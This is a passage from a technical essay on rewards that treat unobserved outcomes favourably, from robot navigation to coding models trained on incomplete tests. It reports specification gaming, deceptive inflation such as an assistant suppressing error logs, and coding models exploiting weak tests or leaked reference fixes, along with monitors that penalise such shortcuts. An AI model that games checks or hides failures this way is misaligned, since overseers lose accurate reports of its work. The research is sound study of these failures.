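A designer who keeps the free default could add a bonus for looking. If the signal is computed at commitment, the bonus would have to exceed 6 metres at $q=0.5$. But a bonus for observations in general may reward the wrong ones. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two options. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but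 leaves a display switched off, or it can keep the display running and see digits and colours produced by a known random rule.

One common bonus is larger for observations the agent has made less often. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. Two bonuses for hard-to-predict observations have the same effect. The display keeps producing varied output, which earns the bonus even though it reveals nothing about the alarm.

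Bonuses for changes in the agent's beliefs can work better. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, a strictly more informative policy always gains more total information, without discounting. These results concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly, so a learner that doesn't reach the maximum might still inspect the machine.

### Good's theorem and the missing premise

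The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. A signal that gets worse when the robot makes a free observation seems to contradict this theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence.

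Good had several forerunners. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note published long after his death, and Leonard Savage proved one independently in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave two closely related arguments about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation. Define

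$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is what act $A_j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent who observes first can choose a different act for each result, while one who doesn't has to choose a single act for all of them. Therefore

$$\sum_k\max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k).$$

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent who observes first can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the agent observes. In the fork at $q=0.5$, the left side is larger by 5 metres, which is the value of a free look.

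In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem as usually stated is false because its proof relies on further presuppositions. One is that observing does not affect anything the acts' success depends on. The fork meets this condition, since looking at the passage doesn't open or close it.

Good's inequality relies on the premise that $u_{ij}$ depends only on the act and the state of the world, which fails here. Entering a blocked passage takes 36 metres whether or not the robot looked first, but the signal records 10 metres if the robot didn't look and 36 if the map shows the obstacle. The two sides of the inequality then use different utilities, so it no longer has to hold. A policy that avoids looking may be a rational way to maximise the score, because not looking improves an act's score without improving its outcome.

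### A robot that closes its eyes

The same problem arises when an agent can't fully observe whether it has met its goal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call such goals partially observed. Most reinforcement learning assumes that the agent receives the right reward directly, even if it sees only part of its surroundings. An office-cleaning robot has no such reward. Its task is to make the whole office clean, but its cameras give only a partial, imperfect view.

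If the robot earns its reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes and leave the office dirty. The signal counts unseen floor as clean, much as an incomplete set of software tests counts untested code as correct. Looking at more of the floor can never lower the number of messes seen. This is the earlier inequality with messes in place of metres. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that the robot might disable its vision or cover messes with something opaque. Covering a mess changes the office as well as what the robot sees, and could make the mess harder for people to find.

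This robot is fictional, but it helps test possible remedies. Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward wouldn't help. A cap rules out abnormally high scores, but a robot with its eyes closed scores the same as one in a spotless office. A cap low enough to remove the benefit of closing its eyes would also remove the reward for cleaning.

In principle, a reward based only on the robot's actions and observations can always lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true objective, but it has to depend on the robot's belief about the whole office. Suppose an office has ten rooms and each contains a mess with probability 0.3. The expected number of messes is 3, and it doesn't change if the robot closes its eyes. Looking into one room changes that room's contribution from 0.3 to either 1 or 0, which still averages 0.3. The robot can therefore lower the expected number, on average,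 only by cleaning.

This removes the benefit of not looking, but the designer has to know that the probability is 0.3 and work out how every action changes it. Amodei and colleagues warn that such a reward often depends on events far apart in time and is prohibitively hard to use.

### Two recorded cases

The best-known real example involves a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list of recorded cases, traces it to a tweet by the user Custard Smingleigh, who connected a neural network to the Roomba to teach it to drive without bumping into things. The training rewarded speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

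The Roomba's reward treated the absence of a bumper signal as the absence of a collision. Driving backwards moved collisions to the side without sensors, so more of them counted as no collision. This fits the description of a gaming policy, but the evidence is a three-sentence anecdote with no measurements. Retraining the Roomba with a rear bumper sensor would have been a good test. If it had then stopped preferring to drive backwards, the missing sensor would be the likely explanation.

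OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person chooses between two short video clips of the robot's behaviour. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula.

The same method also produced a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators couldn't tell from the image that the hand was too close to the camera. This time the favourable assumption was in people's judgement rather than in the software, since someone who sees a hand in front of an object may reasonably assume that the hand is holding it.

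OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix worked, which supports the explanation that missing depth information caused the behaviour, although the post doesn't report how often it occurred before or after. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, so the learned reward favoured them. This explains the behaviour without any intention to deceive, although later summaries describe the hand as pretending or as fooling the evaluator.

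### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a course of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what might have happened and judges the expected value under that belief. The more one observation's expected value exceeds another's, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer it.

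The standard training method takes these choices as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend on events without any randomness, training therefore favours the policies that maximise

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')\Big]$$

instead of the true expected value $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[G(s)]$. In other words, training maximises how good the outcome looks to the evaluator. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

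#### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in two directions. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the outcomes of a policy, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that $E^+$ is higher and the policy looks better to the evaluator.
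- Overjustification means that $E^-$ is lower but the policy is really worse.

The term "deceptive" doesn't imply that the system intends anything. Overjustification is less obviously a failure, because it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a one-hour meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

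Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not truly optimal, and one that is truly optimal but not optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. We can see why from the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

The policy that training favours has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly optimal policy, but a lower $J$. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. A higher $E^+$ together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ together with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

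Both failures can occur in the fork. Suppose the evaluator sees only the map the robot has when it sets off, and assumes that an unseen passage is open. At $q=0.5$, the evaluator estimates the naive policy's trip at 10 metres, but the true average is 23, so $E^+$ is 13. It correctly estimates 16 metres for the policy of looking first. The evaluator therefore prefers the naive policy, which is deceptive inflation.

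An evaluator who assumes that an unseen passage is blocked makes the opposite mistake. At $q=0.95$, entering the passage directly averages 11.3 metres, but this evaluator estimates 36. Looking first averages 11.5 metres, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so training favours it. The result is overjustification, because the robot travels a metre to look on every trip, mainly to avoid a bad judgement.

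The two failures disappear if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the system follows, understands how the environment works and updates beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$. Such an evaluator would count hidden failures at their real frequency, so the policy would gain nothing on average by hiding them. This case is unrealistic, because someone who knew the policy that well could work out its value without watching it.

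#### Software installation examples

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an assistant that installs two software packages while the evaluator reads only a log. In the first example, the assistant can skip the second package, or try to install it with or without suppressing error messages. If the log doesn't mention the package, the assistant may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, training favours suppressing the errors.

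In the second example, a normal installation produces no message when it succeeds. The assistant can also produce a detailed log, which the evaluator finds tedious. Training may favour the detailed log if the evaluator tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the package, and may favour skipping the package if the evaluator tends to assume that silence means success.

The experiments compared standard training with a version that used information about what the evaluator could see and believe, in four settings with a simulated evaluator.

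| Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that models the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First example: 50% chance of a hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| First example: 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs normally | Skips the package (optimal) |
| Second example: 90% chance of success | Skips the package | Installs normally (optimal) |
| Second example: 10% chance of success | Installs with a detailed log | Installs normally (optimal) |

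Standard training failed in all four settings, and modelling the evaluator fixed three. The remaining failure shows that a correct model of the evaluator may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices can't be used to tell whether one kind of success is worth more than the other. A learned reward that strongly favours success with suppressed errors would fit the feedback perfectly. Lang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the second row and attribute the good result there to luck.

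These examples are good evidence that the mechanism works as the theorem describes, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers chose the beliefs and rewards themselves, and each assistant had only a few possible actions. Real people also don't compute expected values or form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem doesn't predict how large the loss will be. In the fork at $q=0.95$, for example, overjustification adds only 0.2 metres per trip.

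Lang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 that found deceptive behaviour in more realistic systems, namely language models trained on partial observations or on judgements from people with limited time.

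## Incomplete tests as rewards for coding models

Having people judge every attempt is slow, so developers of coding models mostly use automated tests. The model writes a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Tests check only part of what a program does, much as a human evaluator may see only part of what a robot did, and untested behaviour counts as correct. This is probably the largest use of a learning signal that assumes the best about what was not observed.

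*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image library Pillow. A function for inverting images crashed on black-and-white ones. According to the bug report, it should have flipped every pixel. The only test that decides the reward calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward.

### How a test suite becomes a reward

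Many training tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed on GitHub. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the developer's tests. The usual check on such a task, described in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), is that the tests must fail on the original code and pass with the developer's fix. Passing this check shows that the reward is attainable, but not that only correct fixes earn it.

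Let $T$ be the set of situations that the tests cover. The reward for a program $p$ is

$$R_T(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p \text{ behaves correctly in every situation in } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Adding correct tests to $T$ gives a larger set $T'$ with $R_{T'}(p)\le R_T(p)$, because a new test can expose a mistake but can't remove one. Similarly, revealing a cell can't shorten an optimistic path.

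| Navigation | Coding |
|---|---|
| Observed cell | Behaviour that a test checks |
| Unknown cell | Behaviour that no test checks |
| Blocked cell counted as free | False positive: a wrong program passes |
| Free cell mistaken for a blocked one | False negative: a correct program fails |

False negatives occur when a test requires something that the bug report does not mention. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the report called for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the developer's exact sentence.

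An important difference from navigation is that a robot partly controls which cells it observes, whereas a coding model's tests usually exist before it writes anything. The model therefore can't raise its reward by keeping behaviour untested.

In the fork, the naive policy scores better than looking first, but a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward of 1 as a correct program. Training favours the wrong program only if it is easier to produce or passes more reliably.

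A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), shows what the tie does. The model writes several solutions to the same task, and each solution $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that three of eight solutions are correct, two are false positives and three fail. All five that pass get an advantage of 0.77. With complete tests, the correct ones would get 1.29 and the two false positives −0.77.

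If training multiplied the probability of every passing solution by the same factor, incorrect solutions would make up the same share of passing solutions as before. Incomplete tests would then leave the model's existing mistakes uncorrected, but would not favor solutions that exploit gaps in the tests over correct ones.

### How often wrong programs pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, by asking Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developer's reference fix.

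Patches for 14 tasks passed. On three tasks, every passing patch matched the reference fix apart from trivial differences. For the other 11, another model wrote scripts that ran the patch and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. Each of the 11 tasks had at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, which gives a rate of 22.4 per cent. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 28.6 per cent because it lacked this check.

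The rate depends on which model looks for gaps. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, it averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs, or 32.0 per cent when the model saw none of the reference fix. Behaving differently from the reference fix isn't always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the rates for the two models that saw part of the fix to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent.

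These figures measure what a model can find when someone asks it to cheat. Rajan also examined solutions that developers had kept for training a coding model because they passed the tests. Of these 873 solutions, 19.4 per cent differed from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4 per cent in a second training set and 2.3 per cent in a third. No person labelled these cases, and a second reviewing model judged more than 6.9 per cent of the first set to be wrong.

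Other audits suggest that incomplete tests are common. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks and found that a plausible wrong patch could earn the full reward on 30.0 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues sampled patches from a model with 9 billion parameters and classed 26.1 per cent of those that passed as false positives. They counted only patches that broke existing behaviour, so the real share may be higher.

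#### Why a model's opinion of a test is unreliable

Adding tests is the obvious repair. Rajan had one language model write tests to block the wrong patches and a second model judge whether each test would do so. A useful test passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. The second model judged 92 times that a test would block its target, and Rajan then ran the tests.

| What running the test showed | Verdicts |
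|---|---|
| It passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch | 31 |
| It fails on the reference fix | 14 |
| It passes on both | 16 |
| The run could not settle the question | 31 |

The judge was therefore wrong on 30 of the 61 verdicts that execution could decide. In 14 cases, it approved a test that would also block the reference fix. When Rajan re-examined a sample of these tests, each had a bug, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. In the other 16 cases, the test ran properly but didn't detect the mistake in the wrong patch. Both errors are easy to make when reading a test, because a test with either flaw can still look plausible.

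A simple filter removes tests that fail on the reference fix. Of the new tests that either passed or failed on the reference fix, it discarded 61.9 per cent. Even with the filter, the judge was wrong on 16 of 42 decidable verdicts. In the unfiltered run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

Stricter tests can also reject more correct programs. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests reduced the false-positive rate from 20.28 to 3.00 per cent, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100 to 80.52 per cent.

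### Training on leaky and repaired tests

Audits show that wrong programs can earn a reward, but not how training on such rewards affects a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), by a different Zhang, comes closest to a causal test. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before seeing the results.

Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In the leaky version, the reward came from the collection's original tests, about three per problem. The repaired version replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 training steps, with the same tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computing.

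Zhang then measured how often each model solved 292 problems it had not trained on, always grading with the larger set of tests. The criterion was whether the data could rule out that training on the leaky tests lowered the solve rate by 1.5 percentage points or more.

The models trained on the repaired tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on their lead was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set. The experiment detected no average harm and ruled out a large average harm at this scale. Zhang doesn't claim the effect is zero, because five runs per version can't reliably detect a true difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

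The margin was large compared with the gains from training. Both versions improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the rest. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average improvement, so the result allows for a loss that a developer might care about.

#### What the leaky tests paid for

The leaky version earned 8.37 points more training reward, but this brought almost no improvement on new problems. A developer who compared the two training curves would have preferred the leaky tests.

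About 15 per cent of the solutions that earned a reward in the leaky version failed the larger set of tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failures and found that 47.57 per cent were wrong, with a 95 per cent interval from 36.4 to 60.5. The others failed for reasons such as faulty new tests, invalid inputs or time limits. So only about 7 per cent of the leaky version's rewards went to programs confirmed to be wrong, which may partly explain why the harm was too small to detect.

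A check that took little compute predicted where this would happen. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The experiment was then repeated with two other small models.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the advance check and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
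| Extra false positives on problems flagged as leaky (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of the repaired version on new problems flagged as leaky (points) | 1.60 | −1.39 | Positive but uncertain |

The upper bound on average harm was below 1.5 points for all three models. The last row of the table comes from an analysis that Zhang chose after seeing the data. It suggests some harm on leaky problems for the Qwen model but the opposite for the DeepSeek model, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

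The experiment also doesn't show what happens with larger models, longer tasks or much longer training. Zhang did run the two other models for 800 steps and found no increase in false positives, but for the Llama model, the test had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a rise of about four points.

### Larger models and real software

Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 harder tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs. They trained it with and without extra tests to catch false positives, using three random seeds for each version. The extra tests lowered the score on one benchmark by 0.1 points and raised it on another by 1.1, both well within the variation between seeds.

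This null result is weaker than Zhang's. The extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. The benchmarks' tests are also incomplete, so a model that wrote fewer wrong programs that pass them would not score higher for it. The walking-video simulator had the same problem, because it treated unobserved ground as free when it measured success.

False negatives seem to have done more harm in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the tasks they judged had a test that a correct fix could fail. When they removed or repaired such tasks and kept the number and difficulty of tasks the same, the trained model scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks. Dropping every task that the untrained model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such improvement on average. It removed many faulty tasks, but in most of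 those every solution failed, so the model had nothing to learn from them anyway.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that false positives matter. They took 4,889 tasks whose tests an audit had found too loose, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests did better at every comparison point. It solved 59.1 per cent of the held-out problems at step 200, while the other model never exceeded 55.5 per cent up to step 350.

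On the training tasks, the looser original tests again made the worse policy look better. By step 250, the model trained with them had mastered 40.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 29.0 per cent for the other model.

Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so part of the gap could be chance. Zhang and colleagues' scores on a similar benchmark had standard deviations of 1 to 2 points across repeated runs. Another plausible explanation for the difference in the results is that a favourable assumption does more harm when more of the reward depends on it. The audit rated the tests as too loose for every task in Liu and colleagues' experiment, whereas the advance check flagged fewer than a third of Zhang and colleagues' training problems.

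### Uncorrected mistakes and learned exploits

*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes two ways a wrong solution can pass. Ordinary false positives arise passively from weak tests, for example when a model tries to solve the task and no test covers its mistake. In active exploitation, the model uses a shortcut, such as finding the reference solution or interfering with the tests. The tests check only the finished code, so they can't detect how the model produced it.

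Active exploitation also weakens the earlier claim that a coding model doesn't control what gets observed. If the model can change the tests, it can affect which mistakes they reveal.

#### Evidence that training leaves mistakes uncorrected

Zhang found that the share of false positives was already at its long-run level when training began. It then stayed flat in two of the three models and fell slightly in the third, which is close to what one would expect if wrong programs that pass the tests earn the same reward as correct ones. The same wrong outputs appeared when Zhang sampled from the models before training and kept only solutions that passed the leaky tests. For 9 of the 11 persistent kinds of mistake, they were at least as common in these samples as after training.

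The wrong programs also didn't converge on a shared trick for passing the tests. For the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating.

The tie did not hold in every group. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups where at least one solution passed, every passing solution was a false positive, so only wrong programs were rewarded. But judging by the published counts, each problem came up only about three times per run, so the model had little chance to learn a mistake specific to one problem.

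Zhang and colleagues found something similar on real software. Throughout training, their extra tests rejected about 19 per cent of the patches that passed the original tests on the affected tasks, so false positives did not become more common. Adding the extra tests to training barely reduced them. In two pairs of runs, the model trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the model trained without them.

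#### Evidence that training teaches exploitation

Shortcuts that work on many tasks can spread quickly. In one run by Liu and colleagues, the training environment accidentally gave the model access to information about the reference fixes. The share of attempts in which the model looked for this information rose from about 5 per cent at step 10 to 99 per cent by step 200. For that to happen, the odds of the model looking for it need to grow by only about 4 per cent per step, so a shortcut with even a small advantage can take over if training keeps rewarding it.

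The Qwen Team also found that, without monitoring, their model's pass rate could stay high late in training even as its rate of legitimate solutions fell sharply. They then trained with a monitor that penalised suspicious shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, 0.56 per cent of attempts passed using a flagged shortcut, compared with 28.57 per cent without the monitor, and legitimate solutions rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The same monitor classified solutions as legitimate, so any shortcut it missed would make these results look too good.

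*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes. Models that rarely exploited the loopholes at first could come to exploit them in most attempts. A higher initial rate of exploitation didn't always mean this happened sooner. The same starting model also behaved differently depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

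A comparison of finished models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. The one trained with reinforcement learning from the base model exploited shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the other in 0.6 per cent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the gap.

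#### What makes a gap learnable

The two sets of results are compatible if the kind of gap matters more than the number of gaps. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned the same reward as a correct one and usually worked on only one problem. A shortcut to the reference fix succeeds where an honest attempt might fail, so training favours the shortcut. It also works on many tasks, so what the model learns on one task helps on the next.

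Controlled experiments on arithmetic support this explanation. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a program that checks answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result, since a wrong answer that passed once would often fail the next time. Consistent false positives could do lasting damage. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, almost every answer soon earned a reward and progress stopped, which is a form of lock-in.

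In another version, any answer containing a particular word earned a reward. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and mostly kept doing correct arithmetic, although its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began to write code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The damage depended on which behaviour the error encouraged, and the initial rate of false positives didn't predict how bad the damage would be.

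An initial audit can therefore locate weak tests without showing whether a model will learn to exploit them. Nobody has repeated Zhang's preregistered comparison with a much stronger model. Rajan's audit gives some reason to expect a different result, since the stronger attacker found gaps in more than twice as many tasks. But that attacker was told to look for gaps, whereas a model in training would have to discover that looking for them increases its reward.

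## What can replace the optimistic assumption

A designer who drops the free-space assumption still has to decide how to score unseen cells. The designer can assume the worst, train the robot where a complete map is available, predict the missing part of the map, or mark that part as unknown and penalize the robot for relying on it. For most values of $q$ in the fork, a good replacement should lead the robot to look first.

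### Assuming the worst

If the designer counts the passage as blocked, the trained robot always takes the known route and never looks, because the known route scores 20 metres and looking scores 21, as shown earlier. At $q=0.5$, the robot travels 3 metres less on average than the naive policy. At $q=0.9$, it travels 7.4 metres more, because the naive policy averages only 12.6.

This default ignores any evidence about how often passages are open. Pessimistic methods for learning from fixed records use a penalty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step $h$, it estimates the value of action $a$ in state $s$ from the records and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ for uncertainty:

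$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\big(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The first term on the right is the estimated reward for this step plus the estimated value of the next state. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that value becomes $\hat V_h$, which is used to compute the estimate for the step before. The penalty must be large enough to exceed the estimate's error everywhere with high probability. The penalty is the exploration bonus from bandit algorithms with its sign reversed.

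With the same high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation runs only over situations that the optimal policy meets. The records can therefore be useless about everything else without weakening the guarantee.

A task with a single step shows why. Let $v(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat v(a)$ its estimate, $\hat a$ the action with the highest value of $\hat v-\Gamma$, and $a^*$ the best action. Then

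$$v(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;v(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The outer inequalities hold because no error exceeds its penalty, and the middle one holds because the learner chose $\hat a$. The same argument works with any other action in place of $a^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as any action the records cover well.

#### What the records must contain

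Suppose a company has records from many buildings with $q=0.5$. On most trips the robot took the known route, but on ten it looked first and averaged 16 metres. Trips of this kind are between 11 and 21 metres long, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 95 per cent margin of about $12.2/\sqrt{n}$ metres for $n$ trips. With ten trips, the pessimistic estimate is 19.9 metres, just under the known route's 20, so the robot learns to look first without needing any record of anyone entering the passage without looking.

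The 7.4-metre loss at $q=0.9$ also disappears with enough evidence. Direct trips range from 10 to 36 metres, which widens the margin, but about 19 of them averaging the expected 12.6 metres would bring the pessimistic estimate below 20 metres.

If every recorded trip took the known route, more records don't help. At $q=0.5$, the robot still does 4 metres per trip worse than one that looks first. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, compare this to a mediocre doctor who always gives a certain patient the same treatment. Their guarantee has an extra term for good actions that never appear in the records, and this term doesn't shrink as more records are added. It is zero if the records cover everything that one optimal policy does.

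The value of pessimism also depends on how patchy the records are. Yin and colleagues note that if the records cover every reachable situation and action, choosing the policy with the highest estimate already achieves the best possible worst-case rate. Steier advises designers to estimate coverage first and, where it is poor, to hold back a new policy until they have collected more data.

Importance sampling avoids assumptions about untried actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that it weights each recorded trip by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes did everything the new one would do. But the weights multiply at each step. If a robot chose at random among three behaviours at each of 20 forks, only about one trip in 3.5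 billion would match a given policy at every fork.

#### Ending the trip at the edge of the known

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, build the pessimism into a simulated world. Their method learns a model of the environment from the records and flags every state-action pair for which it can't guarantee that the model is accurate. In the simulated world, a flagged pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a bad reward at every step. An ordinary planner or learner then finds a good policy in this world.

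HALT is the pessimistic counterpart of the imaginary state in R-max. An agent trained with MOReL avoids unknown actions because, unlike R-max's agent, it cannot learn from them.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no policy scores much better in the pessimistic world than in the real one, and that any excess comes from errors in the learned model and the estimated starting conditions. A good score is therefore trustworthy, which is not the case under the free-space assumption. A bad score may only mean that the records were sparse.

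With plenty of data, the loss depends mainly on how soon the optimal policy reaches something unknown. If $T$ is the step at which this happens and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, the limit on the loss is the average of $\gamma^{T}$ multiplied by the full range of possible returns. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 37 per cent of the range if $T$ is always 100, but under 1 per cent if it is always 500. In the fork, the optimal policy meets the unknown at its first decision. If all records follow the known route, entering the passage and looking at it are both unknown actions, so MOReL rules them out.

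On standard benchmarks for learning from fixed data, MOReL matched or exceeded the best known result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and data set, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. These benchmarks test whether a policy copes with limited data, but they don't test whether it gathers information before committing to a route.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the same construction but gives the terminal state a reward of zero, which is pessimistic if ordinary rewards are positive. But if the reward in the fork is minus the distance driven, zero is better than any completed trip, so the robot would head for the unknown.

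Ending the trip also prevents the robot from crossing even a small unknown patch. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL with MOPO, a similar method that instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A robot trained with MOPO can still cross the patch if the gain is large enough.

### Training with the complete map

The designer can let the robot drive through a complete simulated building while showing it only what its sensors would detect, as in CORE Planner's training. If the signal is the distance the robot actually travels, then in the fork at $q=0.5$ training favours looking first.

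This is sound only if the training buildings resemble the real ones in the respects that matter. If the designer's models show every door open, they contain the same favourable assumption even though no cell on the map is unknown. Then $q$ is 1 during training, and the naive policy scores best again.

*Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis, 2026) uses the complete map this way to train a small drone. The program uses the map to compute rewards and detect collisions but withholds it from the policy, which receives a depth image and a local map built from recent readings.

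#### Copying a planner that sees everything

The designer can also use a planner to compute the shortest path on the complete map, then train the robot to copy that path. The robot often learns faster this way than when its own trip is scored, because it gets a correct answer at every step instead of a score at the end.

But the planner's moves depend on information the robot doesn't have. In the fork, the planner enters the passage when it is open and takes the known route when it is blocked. Both situations look the same to the robot at the start, so a policy that copies the planner faithfully enters the passage at random on a share $q$ of trips. Its average distance is

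$$q(36-26q)+20(1-q),$$

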